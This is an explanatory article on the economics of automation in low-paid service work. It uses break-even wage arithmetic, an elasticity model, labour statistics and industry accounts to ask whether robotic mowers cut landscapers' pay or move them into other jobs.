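# Whether cheap robots cut the pay of landscapers and other low-paid service workers or move them into other jobs

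## How a cheap machine limits what a person can charge

Automation means having machines do work that people did before. Economists have argued about its effect on wages since David Ricardo in the 1820s, and most modern research concerns factories and, more recently, offices. Mowing lawns, picking fruit, driving passengers and looking after old people attracted less attention because for a long time machines did such work badly or not at all. Companies now sell robotic mowers and driverless taxi rides to the same customers who used to hire gardeners and cab drivers. These jobs are often called low-skilled because they require little formal education or training, but the label doesn't describe the workers or the effort involved.

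When a machine can do a service cheaply, customers will not pay a person much more than the machine costs. Workers can then accept lower pay, do the parts of the job that the machine cannot do, change occupation or stop working. Lower pay and lost jobs are better understood as two possible results of the same pressure than as competing predictions, which is how public argument tends to treat them. Simple arithmetic shows what determines which one occurs.

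### What the customer will pay and what the worker will take

A customer's reservation price is the most that customer will pay for a service, given the alternatives. A homeowner may still value each mowing at $100 but refuse to pay a gardener $60 because a machine does it for $50.

Machines are only one alternative to paying a person, and often not the cheapest. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied parcel stations on 32 Chinese university campuses where customers could pay for delivery by a courier or a robot vehicle. Customers paid for delivery of 241,517 of about 7.5 million parcels, roughly 3 per cent. They fetched the rest themselves, and that option limits what a courier can charge just as a robot does.

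Workers also have a limit in the bargain, called the reservation wage, which is the lowest pay at which they will take or keep a job. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York measures it by asking people to imagine a job offer in a line of work they would consider and to give "the lowest wage or salary you would accept", as quoted on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The New York Fed's *SCE Labor Market Survey* (2026) reports an average answer of $88,387 a year in July 2026, a record for the series. That average includes graduates and high earners, so it doesn't show what a landscaper would accept. A worker's reservation wage depends mostly on the outside option, which is the best job or income that worker could have instead of the present one.

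A person gets hired when the most the customer will pay covers fuel, equipment and the lowest pay the worker will accept. A cheap machine lowers the most the customer will pay, but it doesn't directly change what the worker could earn elsewhere, at least while the machine does only one kind of work.

### The break-even wage

Suppose a job takes a human crew h hours of labour, and the crew's other costs (fuel, wear on the mower, the truck) come to K. At an hourly wage of w, the crew costs K + wh. A machine does the same job for R, which has to be its full cost: the purchase price spread over all the jobs it will do, electricity, repairs, insurance, and the pay of whoever sets it out, frees it when it gets stuck and keeps an eye on it. The crew and the machine cost the same when

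K + wh = R

and solving for the wage gives the break-even wage:

w* = (R − K)/h

Above w*, the machine is cheaper. Below it, the crew is. So w* is a price ceiling on the crew's labour, in the sense of a limit that comes from the machine's cost and not from any law. (The derivation assumes that competition keeps prices close to costs. If a contractor takes a steady profit on each job, it can go into K.)

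Suppose mowing a large lawn requires two hours of labour and $15 of other costs. The crew earns $20 an hour, so a mow costs $55. The workers could get $14 an hour in a nearby warehouse and would leave if mowing paid less than that.

If a robotic mower does the lawn for $65, the break-even wage is $25, so the customer keeps the crew and pay stays at $20. But if a shortage of gardeners pushed wages up, they would stop rising at $25, because customers would then start buying machines. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, generalizes this point with a model of an economy where machines can in principle do everything. In this model, even the work that people keep pays less than it would cost to automate it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

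If the price of a robotic mow falls to $49, w* is $17, which lies between the warehouse wage and the crew's current pay of $20 an hour. The crew now costs $6 more than the machine and would have to accept $17 an hour to match it. The workers would still prefer that to the warehouse, so they take the cut and keep the work. Each loses 15 per cent of hourly pay, but the number of jobs doesn't change.

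At $35 a mow, w* drops to $10. To match the machine, the workers would have to accept $4 an hour less than the warehouse pays, so they leave. Their pay falls from $20 an hour to $14, and this $6 loss doesn't grow if the machine gets cheaper still, because once w* is below the reservation wage, the loss depends on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere. The $10 wage doesn't appear in wage statistics because no one earns it.

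What real robotic mowers cost, and whether they are anywhere near these figures, is a matter for the section on landscapers. A few things follow from the formula alone:

- The wage moves by a larger percentage than the machine's cost, because K comes off first. If the machine starts level with the crew at $55 and gets 10 per cent cheaper, w* falls by about 14 per cent. A machine that costs less than K would undercut a crew that worked for nothing.
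- Better equipment in human hands raises the ceiling. With a faster mower that cuts the job to an hour and a half and raises K to $18, the break-even wage against a $49 machine is about $20.70 and not $17, so the crew need not take a cut at all.
- A wage cut weakens the case for buying the machine. At $20 an hour, switching to the $49 machine saves the customer $6 a mow; at $18 it saves $2.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) includes this last effect in a model of competing firms. In the model, a firm saves the wage minus the machine's cost on each task it automates, so falling pay delays the start of automation but does not rule it out.

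*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same logic for office jobs. It derives a wage ceiling for tasks that AI software can do: the rental price of computing power, times the amount of computing per hour of software labour, times the number of software hours that equal one human hour. Firms use whichever costs less, people or software, and if they use both, the wage must equal the ceiling. Zhu observes that the workers' own supply of labour doesn't affect the wage in that last case. The machine's cost alone sets it, as long as the machine and the person are perfect substitutes and both are at work. With rough 2024–2025 prices, Zhu gets a ceiling of about $2 an hour for a task on which a leading AI model matches a person. At that wage, as with the $35 mower, people would do something else.

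A minimum wage can also hold pay above the break-even wage. If the minimum were $18, the gardeners could not offer to work for $17, though they would accept it, and the customer would use the $49 machine. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, provides decent evidence that employers respond this way. It used US Census data on manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage raised the likelihood of robot adoption by about 8 per cent of its average level. The study covers factories, not gardening, but the comparison across borders makes it hard to attribute the result to local economic conditions.

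The economist Adachi matched the prices of Japanese industrial robots to the US occupations whose tasks those robots perform. Between 1992 and 2007, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of the robots went with 1.2 per cent lower annual wage growth in the occupation. These, too, are industrial machines, but the finding does show pay in an occupation following the price of the machine that does its work, and everything above depends on that link.

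### Why the ceiling is loose

In the invented example, a $49 machine lowers pay to $17 but no lower. Real markets are less exact, mostly because a job involves more than one task and customers differ.

A gardener mows, and also prunes, edges, plants, hauls branches and notices that the irrigation has failed. A machine that only mows puts a ceiling on the price of mowing. If the crew has to come anyway to prune, the truck is already in the driveway, and the extra cost of mowing by hand is lower. Put K at $9 instead of $15 and the break-even wage against the $49 machine is back at $20. (A crew could of course bring the robot along in the truck, which would cut R as well.)

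Pay for the remaining tasks is harder to predict. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that a worker's income can rise when a machine takes over part of a job. In their model, tasks are complementary, so poor work on one lowers the value of all the others. A worker freed from the automated task can concentrate on the remaining ones, and a larger, cheaper output now depends on them. In that case, measures that add up the share of automatable tasks in an occupation will overstate how many people the machine displaces.

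Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends instead on whether the machine takes over the expert part of a job or the simple part. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls while new workers come in. If it takes over the simple part, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. Mowing is presumably the simple part of landscaping, so on this account a robotic mower would raise the hourly pay of people who can prune an old fruit tree but would not help someone hired to push a mower. A rise in an occupation's average pay therefore does not prove that its former members are better off.

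R and h both vary from one garden to the next. A flat, fenced half-acre suits a machine, while a terraced plot with three gates and a pond needs so much supervision that the machine may cost more than the crew. w* therefore varies within an occupation, and workers can shift towards the jobs where it is high. Customers' preferences also vary with the occasion. Of the campus parcels for which people paid, robots carried 57 per cent and couriers 43 per cent. Li and colleagues found that customers were about 11 per cent more likely to pick the robot for items such as contraceptives and lingerie, and slightly more likely to want a person in rain, snow or extreme temperatures. Habit also had a large effect, as people who had used a courier before were far less likely to choose the robot next time.

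Some customers prefer a person, and the formula can account for this. If a customer would pay $10 more per mow to have people do it, the human crew can cost $10 more than the machine before it loses the work. With two hours of labour, the break-even wage rises by $5 an hour. Restrepo treats the "human touch" in much the same way, as the extra cost of making up for a machine not being human, rather than as a permanent barrier to automating the work.

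The size of the premium in practice is uncertain, and estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask. *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini and Thaichon, 2025) pooled 62 studies with 19,668 participants and found that service by robots generally made customers feel less positive, and less inclined to buy or return, than service by people. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 people about 940 occupations. According to the Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, the respondents accepted automation in about 30 per cent of the occupations as things stood, and in 58 per cent when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. Much of the resistance was therefore about quality and price, but respondents still did not accept automation in the remaining 42 per cent.

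People can express feelings and principles in a survey without spending anything, but in *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had them spend real money. Participants designed small computer games with the help of an AI coding tool, and an AI designed others with no human input. Buyers then stated what they would pay to play each game, under rules that rewarded honest answers. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. Knowing that a person had made the game, and in some cases that the money would go to that person, added nothing measurable to what buyers offered.

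People use a game alone, so the result may not carry over to services such as care of the elderly, where the worker's company is part of what the customer buys. Mowing seems closer to the game. Many customers are out when the gardener comes, and they are unlikely to pay a large premium for a person they do not see.

Fornino and Manera (2020) show that firms may also keep hiring people who cost more than robots, even where the two are perfect substitutes. Demand goes up and down, changing the number of machines is expensive, and firms can hire and dismiss workers quickly, so they use people to cover the peaks. This probably fits seasonal outdoor work rather well, but the drawback for workers is that in the model they get short spells of employment instead of steady jobs.

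### How much pay falls, and how many people leave

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and all workers are identical, either every worker takes the pay cut or every worker leaves the occupation. When machines are imperfect substitutes and workers differ, some of the effect shows up as lower pay and some as people changing jobs. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) gives a short formula for how much of each to expect. In its model, each occupation combines workers and machines to produce something, customers divide their spending among the occupations' output, and workers with different strengths choose the occupation where they earn the most.

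Three elasticities govern the result. An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds, in percentage terms, to a small percentage change in another.

- The substitution elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how readily employers replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper.
- The demand elasticity, ψ (psi), measures how much more of a service customers buy when its price falls.
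- The reallocation elasticity, κ (kappa), measures how readily workers change occupation when relative pay changes.

Now let machines improve in one occupation, and write w for the ratio of new pay to old pay there and P for the ratio of new to old unit cost, meaning the cost of producing one unit of the service with whatever mix of people and machines is cheapest. Leaving aside factors common to all occupations, the amount that customers' money provides for labour in the occupation changes by a factor of

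w^(1 − σ) × P^(σ − ψ)

and the share of workers who choose the occupation changes by a factor of w^κ. In equilibrium the two must match. Setting them equal, taking logarithms and comparing the occupation with any other gives

ln(relative pay change) = [(σ − ψ)/(σ + κ − 1)] × ln(relative unit cost change)

where each change is again a ratio of new to old, so that a 20 per cent fall is 0.8.

The top of the fraction compares two effects of a cheaper machine. Employers use fewer workers for each lawn (σ), but lawn care gets cheaper and customers buy more of it (ψ). If σ is larger, demand for workers falls, and so does their relative pay. If ψ is larger, relative pay rises, even though each lawn needs less labour. If they are equal, relative pay does not change. The terms in the bottom of the fraction make the change in pay smaller. When pay drops, some workers leave, which makes those who remain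 scarcer (κ), and employers shift back towards using people because they cost less (σ − 1).

The table below shows an occupation whose unit cost falls by 20 per cent relative to others. The last column comes from the same model, in which the occupation's relative share of workers changes by the same factor as its relative pay, raised to the power κ.

| σ | ψ | κ | Relative pay | Relative employment |
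| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −11% | −20% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | −4% | −31% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +6% | +12% |

For the top row, the fraction is (3 − 1)/(3 + 2 − 1), or one half. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, and half of that is −0.112, which converts back to a fall of about 11 per cent.

These elasticities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for robotic mowers. The values Carpena and Galle use for the spread of AI language software help show which rows are extreme. Their σ ranges from 0.9 to 3 depending on the occupation, their ψ is 1.34, and their estimates of κ are between about 3 and 5, lower for older workers than for younger ones. A pay cut of 11 per cent is therefore near the severe end. With their average σ of 1.95 and a κ of 5.3, the same 20 per cent fall in relative cost lowers relative pay by only about 2 per cent and relative employment by about 11 per cent. A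 ψ of 4 would mean that customers respond to price about three times as strongly as in their calibration, which is possible for a service many households now do without but needs evidence.

The strict ceiling from the lawn example is a limiting case of this formula. As σ grows very large, the fraction approaches one whatever the other two elasticities are, and relative pay falls by as much as relative cost. Workers' freedom to leave protects the pay of those who stay only because machines cannot perfectly replace them.

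The unit cost in the formula includes wages, so it depends partly on what happens to pay, and a 20 per cent fall in it is not the same as a 20 per cent fall in the price of a machine. Carpena and Galle do prove, however, that better machines always lower the occupation's relative unit cost. The pay changes are also relative to other occupations. When machines make the whole economy richer, real pay can rise everywhere but rise less in the exposed occupation, as it does in their simulation of language software. Real pay can also fall. When they made machines 10 per cent more productive in one occupation out of three, real pay in that occupation fell once σ reached about 2.

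"Pay" here also means pay for a fixed amount of effective work, such as the rate per lawn. The people with the least talent for that particular job tend to leave first, which raises the average for those who remain. In the model's simplest version, this keeps average earnings equal across occupations even though everyone who stays takes the full cut. Average wages in an occupation can therefore hide much of the loss to the people who were in it when the machine arrived.

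Cheap machines therefore both lower pay and move workers into other jobs, and κ determines the balance between the two. The first two rows of the table have the same machines and customers. Where workers find it hard to move, a fifth of them leave, in relative terms, and the rest earn 11 per cent less. Where they move easily, nearly a third leave, and the rest earn 4 per cent less. The more easily workers leave, the less pay falls for those who stay. But workers who leave easily may not find better jobs. Brito and Curl (2020), in *Automation Does Not Kill Jobs. It Increases Inequality*, assume that every displaced worker finds another job, yet most workers in their model of the US economy end up poorer, because a new job pays well only if it requires an ability that few of the other displaced workers have.

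## Landscapers and robotic mowers

The United States had about 1.19 million landscaping and groundskeeping workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Grounds Maintenance Workers*. Their median pay was $18.82 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. Entry-level jobs typically require no formal education, and most people learn the work in a month or less. The Bureau expects employment to grow by about 5 per cent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. It attributes this growth to rising demand for lawn care from homeowners, universities and companies, and its explanation does not mention robots.

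Turnover is high. The Bureau expects about 162,500 openings a year in the wider group of 1.3 million grounds maintenance workers, or one for every eight jobs, many of them to replace people who change occupation or retire. A landscaping firm that bought robots could therefore shrink its crews quickly by not replacing workers who leave. This would hurt the people it would otherwise have hired, but it wouldn't have to dismiss anyone.

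Landscapers' median pay was $12.65 an hour in May 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Consumer prices rose by about 34 per cent between then and May 2025, so the median rose by about 11 per cent in real terms, compared with only about 3 per cent for all occupations. The table makes the same comparison for the rest of the pay range, with 2025 figures from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, a Labor Department database.

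| Position in the pay range | May 2016 | 2016 pay in 2025 prices | 2025 | Real change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $9.21 | $12.32 | $14.98 | +22% |
| Lowest-paid quarter earn less than | $10.48 | $14.02 | $17.40 | +24% |
| Median | $12.65 | $16.93 | $18.82 | +11% |
| Best-paid quarter earn more than | $15.76 | $21.09 | $22.52 | +7% |
| Best-paid tenth earn more than | $19.74 | $26.41 | $27.28 | +3% |

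So pay rose during the years when robotic mowers spread, and it rose fastest for the people a mower seems most likely to replace. Pay might still have risen more without robots. But if robots undercut people who push mowers, they should have held down pay at the bottom of the range, and if they made skilled gardeners more valuable, they should have raised it at the top. Something larger outweighed any such effect, most likely higher state minimum wages and a shortage of workers.

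Employment is harder to compare because the 2016 count of 906,570 leaves out the self-employed, while the 2025 count includes them. About a fifth of grounds maintenance workers are self-employed. If that share holds for landscapers, about 950,000 of them were employees in 2025, roughly 5 per cent more than in 2016.

### Which parts of the job a robot does

Landscaping workers mow, edge and fertilise lawns, weed and mulch beds, trim hedges and small trees, plant, water, spray, remove dead trees and watch for disease. Mowing is the only one of these tasks that robots commonly do in 2026, and they leave some of it unfinished. Mike Baum, who manages an equipment dealership in Rochester, New York, told the trade publication OPE+ that a robot works better if it covers 90 per cent of a yard than if it attempts all of it. He sells the robot together with a string trimmer (*The Robots are Ready*,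 OPE+).

Specialised grounds have automated slightly more of the work. Robots collect balls on golf driving ranges and paint lines on sports fields. At Texas A&M University, measuring and painting the practice football fields took up to nine people at least an hour and a half each week. One person now paints a field with a GPS-guided robot, according to Athletic Business' *Turf Care Professionals Entering the Age of Autonomous Mowers, Painters*. However, few landscapers spend much of their time painting lines.

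The best independent test of the larger commercial machines comes from Auburn University in Alabama. *Cutting Edge Technologies* (Erbrick, 2025) compared manual and autonomous zero-turn mowers, which can spin on the spot, in petrol and battery versions. The mowers cut an open square plot and a plot with obstacles. On open plots, the autonomous machines averaged 33.7 minutes an acre, much longer than the manual ones. In preliminary results presented at a 2025 conference, Erbrick also reported that autonomous mowing slowed considerably in complex landscapes.

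A slow mower can still be cheap to run, because a contractor pays for the worker's time and not the mower's. If the worker can weed during the 33.7 minutes the mower takes, the extra minutes cost almost nothing. They add to the cost if someone has to watch the mower, and the Auburn safety tests suggest that someone does. A mower with cameras detected obstacles 93.8 per cent of the time, and one with radar detected them 61.8 per cent of the time. Erbrick concluded that large autonomous mowers cannot run unsupervised where people may be present, and that they best suit sports fields, parks and large campuses.

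The trial is part of a longer project with the universities of Florida and Georgia. *Autonomous Mowing on Trial* (Erbrick, Bartley and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as a test of whether the machines deliver the savings people expect. Most published figures on savings come from people who sell robots.

### A household that stops hiring

A household calculating the break-even wage starts with the price of the robot. Feininger (2026), in *7 Affordable Robotic Mowers Worth Buying In 2026*, lists a Segway model at $999 for lawns of up to 0.15 acres (about 600 square metres) and notes that many good robots cost over $2,000. Owners still have to edge along paths by hand.

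Robotic mowers cost little to run. Researchers at Virginia Tech tested a Stihl robot over the 2018 and 2019 seasons, and it used $41 of electricity to keep an acre mown for a season. OPE+'s *Robotic Mowers Save Landscapers Time and Money, Study Shows* compares this with about $760 for push-mowing the acre twice a week, with labour at $7.25 an hour. The comparison favours the robot because it leaves out the purchase price, but the push-mowing figure is useful for estimating labour. Subtracting $50 for fuel leaves $710, which pays for about 98 hours of work. Over a 26-week season, that is nearly two hours per acre for each cut, or 17 minutes for a 0.15-acre lawn.

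The rest requires assumptions:

- The $999 robot lasts five years. (A school that Baum works with has used the same robots for that long.)
- Electricity costs $6 a year, and blades and repairs cost $60.
- The household would otherwise have hired a weekly mow for 26 weeks.
- The owner spends 15 minutes a week edging and freeing the robot, and values that time at a landscaper's median wage.
- A hired worker needs 40 minutes per visit, including edging and driving, and the firm's other costs come to $8.

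The robot then costs about $10.20 a week and the owner's time $4.70, for a total of $14.90. Subtracting the firm's $8 leaves $6.90 for 40 minutes of work, so the break-even wage is about $10.40 an hour. More than nine in ten landscapers earn more than that, and few of them would accept a cut to that level, so the household stops hiring and nobody's hourly pay visibly falls.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. In each row below, one of them changes and the others stay the same.

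| Changed assumption | Break-even wage |
| --- | --- |
| None | $10.40 |
| The crew would have come every other week | $32.80 |
| The robot costs $2,000 | $22.00 |
| The robot lasts three years | $18.10 |
| The owner's time costs nothing | $3.30 |
| The firm's other costs are $15 a visit | about zero |

Whether a robot saves a household money depends most on how often the crew would have come, because the robot costs almost the same however seldom the household used to hire someone. The purchase price is the next most important factor. With a $2,000 robot, the most a landscaper can earn before the robot becomes cheaper is above the median wage, so a household that needs this more expensive model for a larger or more awkward lawn has no financial reason to drop the crew. Cheap robots therefore threaten the weekly mowing of small, simple lawns and are a much weaker threat elsewhere.

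Baum doesn't think residential robots take business from landscapers, because the larger firms he supplies no longer want quarter-acre or half-acre lots. He sells the robots, so he has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for large firms. Small lawns probably matter more to someone who works alone with a pickup truck and a mower, and the official wage figures leave out self-employed people.

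### A contractor who compares cost per acre

Joe Langton, who owns an Illinois company that sells and installs robotic mowers, told OPE+ about helping a landscaper calculate the full cost of a three-person crew. Wages, truck, trailer and equipment came to about $58 per acre mown. Langton put the cost with two people and a robot at $48 per acre, but said automation would not help a firm that already mows for $22 an acre.

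Neither figure comes with a breakdown, but the calculation can be rebuilt. If a contractor replaces one of the three workers with a $50,000 autonomous mower, the price OPE+ gives, the break-even wage is the mower's cost per acre divided by the hours of labour it saves per acre.

If wages make up 60 per cent of the $58, they pay for 1.85 hours of labour per acre at the median wage, of which one worker in three supplies 0.62. If the mower lasts five years, works 130 days a year and cuts 10 acres a day, it cuts 6,500 acres in its life and costs $7.69 per acre. The break-even wage is then $7.69 divided by 0.62, or about $12.50 an hour.

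That figure assumes the robot's energy and repairs cost the same as the manual mower it replaces. Since $12.50 is well below the median wage, the contractor has a reason to buy the robot. But the cost per acre falls only from $58 to about $54, a smaller saving than Langton's. Reaching $48 would take a mower that cut 48 acres a day. Langton may have assumed a cheaper machine, or a crew whose wages make up more of the cost. If wages were 75 per cent of the $58, a mower that cut 17 acres a day would be enough to reach $48.

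| Changed assumption | Break-even wage |
| --- | --- |
| None | $12.50 |
| The mower cuts 20 acres a day | $6.20 |
| The mower cuts 5 acres a day | $25.00 |
| The mower lasts three years | $20.80 |
| Wages are 75 per cent of the crew's cost | $10.00 |
| Supervising the mower uses up half the labour saved | $25.00 |
| The two remaining workers get $2.50 an hour more | $17.50 |
| The crew started at $22 an acre | $32.90 |

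The number of acres the machine cuts in a day is the most important assumption about it. Jarrett Herold, a co-founder of the mowing company Electric Sheep, has said that a large autonomous mower must cut more than 20 acres a day to justify its cost. At the speed Erbrick measured, 20 acres would take over 11 hours, not counting the time to load the mower on a trailer and drive it to the next site.

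The last row of the table supports Langton's warning about the $22 firm. A crew that cheap uses so little labour per acre that a robot can't save much. This is awkward for the manufacturers, because robots are best suited to open fields, where a person on a wide mower is also fastest.

### How firms rearrange the crew

Charles Brian Quinn, who founded the autonomous-mowing company Greenzie, told OPE+ that a firm saves nothing if the worker just sits there while the robot mows. He advises customers to pick sites with enough manual work that the worker and the machine finish together. One customer of the manufacturer RC Mowers went further and set up a separate crew with a route of large open sites.

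Electric Sheep, a San Francisco company founded in 2019, first rented out robots, then bought landscaping firms so that it could use the robots on its own contracts. Herold described the new crew in the National Association of Landscape Professionals' *Electric Sheep Takes on Landscape Maintenance with Their AI-Powered Robots*. One worker drives a van with eight small autonomous mowers, puts out as many as the site needs, and then trims, edges and blows leaves by hand. The worker also mows with a large manual mower carried in the van. The hand work often takes long enough that the worker doesn't need all eight robots.

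Herold called this the least disruptive way to start. The next step was to add robots to three-person crews, which would spend the time saved on pruning, plant health and talking to customers. The company hoped to reach $1 billion in revenue within three to four years, mostly by buying more firms. Instead, *Oso Electric Equipment acquires Electric Sheep Robotics* (Wessling, 2025) reported that Oso bought the company in October 2025. The two companies had already released a 21-inch mower together, and their plans after the sale centred on equipment and software. The sale doesn't prove that the one-person crew lost money, but this bold attempt to rebuild a landscaping firm around robots did not stay independent for long.

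Electric Sheep had also offered a robot called Verdie for edging, trimming and blowing leaves. If such a robot became cheap and reliable, it would take over most of what the worker in the van does by hand, and that worker's pay and job prospects would change substantially.

Workers don't always let the robots do the mowing. One of Langton's managers argued that the crews needed stand-on mowers on the trailer as a backup. Langton agreed, and the crews then chose to mow themselves instead of using the robot. "Mowing grass is easier than pulling weeds," Langton said. For many workers, riding the mower is the restful part of the day, and a robot leaves them with the kneeling and lifting.

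### Whether the people who stay earn more

Langton reports paying robot crews $2 to $3 an hour more than other landscaping workers, which is 11 to 16 per cent of the median wage. The evidence comes from this one employer, which also sells robots. Some of the extra pay compensates for harder physical work, so the workers gain less than the full raise. Still, the higher pay fits the theory that David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out in *Expertise*.

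Autor and Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise, and assume that each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. In their model, someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

In the model, machines move up the ranking, taking over the easier tasks first. During this stage, workers spend more of their time on the hard tasks and produce more, so their pay rises. Once machines take over the last task that required expertise, anyone can do the remaining work. New workers come in, and pay falls to the level of all other work that anyone can do. The same worker in the model can therefore gain from automation for years and then suddenly lose from it.

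Testing this requires a measure of expertise, and Autor and Thompson build one from the words in task descriptions. People use rare, specialised words when common ones won't do, so a description full of such words probably describes expert work. Autor and Thompson score each word by how often it occurs in ordinary reading material and how widely it spreads across subjects. "Luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "colour" and scores as far more expert. They correct for some rare words that children know and some common ones that children don't, then average the scores over each task and then over each occupation.

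The task descriptions come from two US government catalogues of occupations, dated 1977 and 2018. Autor and Thompson use a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they can match tasks whose wording changed and identify those that disappeared or were new. The expertise change from lost tasks is the average score of the tasks that stayed minus the average score of all the original tasks. They then compare these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

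The main estimates below are per decade and relative to other occupations. Expertise is measured in standard deviations, which show how widely occupations differed in 1980.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3% | +14% |

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with problem-solving, and their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

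Correlations like these could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson also calculate how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks of 1977. This measure depends only on what the job involved before computers spread. For each standard deviation of expertise an occupation stood to gain, its pay grew about 5 per cent more per decade. The predicted gain has no clear effect on employment when nearly all occupations are included. When the researchers drop four occupations that almost collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, a gain of one standard deviation is associated with employment about 16 log points (roughly 15 per cent) lower per decade.

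They drop these four because the model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that only people can do. That is reasonable for testing the model, but the exceptions matter to landscapers. Someone who mows all day on a large crew, while others prune and plant, has no tasks left once a robot does the mowing. The assumption that each worker does all of an occupation's tasks fits a gardener who works alone much better than a crew that divides the work.

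Autor and Thompson could not confidently tell how much of the higher average pay came from raises and how much from less expert workers leaving. Changes in expertise also explain only about 4 per cent of the remaining variation in pay growth between occupations. The effect seems real but modest compared with the other things that affect wages.

### Is mowing the simple part?

Under the theory, the landscapers who remain benefit only if mowing is simpler than the rest of their work. Pay data suggest that mowing is simpler than some of that work. Tree trimmers and pruners earned a median of $24.50 an hour in 2025, 30 per cent more than landscaping workers, and people who spray pesticides earned $22.28. Most states require a licence for spraying, and training for it can take up to a year. Part of the 30 per cent compensates tree workers for danger rather than expertise.

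Mowing isn't obviously simpler than weeding, edging or blowing leaves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a month or less of training for all four tasks, and steering a heavy zero-turn mower around people and parked cars takes more coordination than pulling weeds. So the effect of robotic mowers on landscapers depends on what other work the crew does.

In an invented example, mowing, edging and weeding each score 1 point for skill, pruning scores 3 and diagnosing plant disease scores 4. A gardener who does all five tasks averages 2, which rises to 2.25 without mowing. For a crew that only mows, edges and weeds, the average stays at 1 without mowing, so the theory predicts no gain. If mowing scores 1.5 because handling the machine takes skill, that crew's average falls from 1.17 to 1 without it, and its work becomes slightly easier for outsiders to enter.

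At Electric Sheep, the worker with the van is left mainly with trimming, edging and blowing, while the planned three-person crews were to do more pruning and plant care. A contractor who wants cheap mowing will choose something like the van, and one whose customers will pay for horticulture will choose the larger crew.

Robots also add the task of looking after them. Langton wants to call the workers supervisors of the automation and pay them accordingly. But an operations director at RC Mowers told OPE+ that nearly anyone can run the machines after some training. A high school senior installs many of Baum's machines. In Autor and Thompson's data, adding simple tasks to an occupation is associated with lower pay. A new title probably won't raise wages for long if almost anyone can qualify for it.

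In Autor and Thompson's data, landscaping supervisors earned about 40 per cent more than janitors, averaged over 1980 and 2018, and the supervisors' tasks scored much higher for expertise. Experienced landscapers can become crew leaders, but a firm that replaces three-person crews with one person in a van needs fewer leaders.

### What firms do when they cannot find workers

Manufacturers often say that robots do the jobs landscaping companies can't fill. If so, the robots might displace very few people. Researchers can use a lottery for work visas to study how firms respond to a shortage of workers, although the lottery doesn't involve robots directly.

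The H-2B visa lets US employers bring in foreign workers for seasonal jobs outside farming, and landscaping is among its largest users. Almost none of these jobs require a high school education. Congress capped the visas at 66,000 a year in 1990. For the second half of the 2022 fiscal year, employers asked for 136,555 workers when 33,000 visas were available. Since 2019 the Department of Labor has processed the requests in random order, so some firms get the workers they asked for while similar firms don't.

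Clemens and Lewis (2022), in *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers*, surveyed 472 firms that entered the lotteries of 2021 and 2022. They published their hypotheses and methods before the answers came in, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. Losing the lottery cut a firm's H-2B workforce roughly in half. From the random difference between winners and losers, they estimated how much other things change when a firm employs 1 per cent more H-2B workers:

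- Revenue rises by 0.20 to 0.22 per cent.
- Investment rises by 1.5 to 2.1 per cent.
- Employment of low-skilled US workers rises by 0.06 to 0.19 per cent overall, though some of these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by 0.61 per cent in rural areas.

So the losing firms did not replace the missing workers with Americans. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Winning the visa lottery* (2026), Lewis said that firms denied immigrant workers "just become smaller firms". Substitution and demand have opposing effects here, as they do when a firm buys a cheap machine. A firm with fewer foreign workers has a reason to hire Americans in their place, but it also takes on less work. When customers respond strongly to price and American and foreign workers are poor substitutes for each other, the loss of business has the larger effect, and jobs for Americans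 fall too.

The result most relevant to robots is that firms that lost the lottery invested less than firms that won. This is decent evidence against the idea that a shortage of workers leads landscapers to buy machines. But the survey covered one season at a time, when a firm could hope to win the next lottery, and it measured spending on all equipment, vehicles and buildings. It also dates from 2021 and 2022, when autonomous mowers were worse and more expensive. A firm that expected a permanent shortage in 2026 might well decide differently.

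Researchers cannot use the lottery to measure how a shortage affects visa holders' pay, because the government fixes their wages at the local average for their occupation.

### Why wage trends can't settle the question

The federal government stepped up deportations and workplace raids in 2025, and landscaping depends on immigrants more than almost any other low-paid service industry. Having fewer available workers should raise pay. Higher pay makes robots more attractive, so contractors will tend to buy them where wages are rising. A simple comparison between cities could then show higher pay where there are more robots, even if each robot lowers pay.

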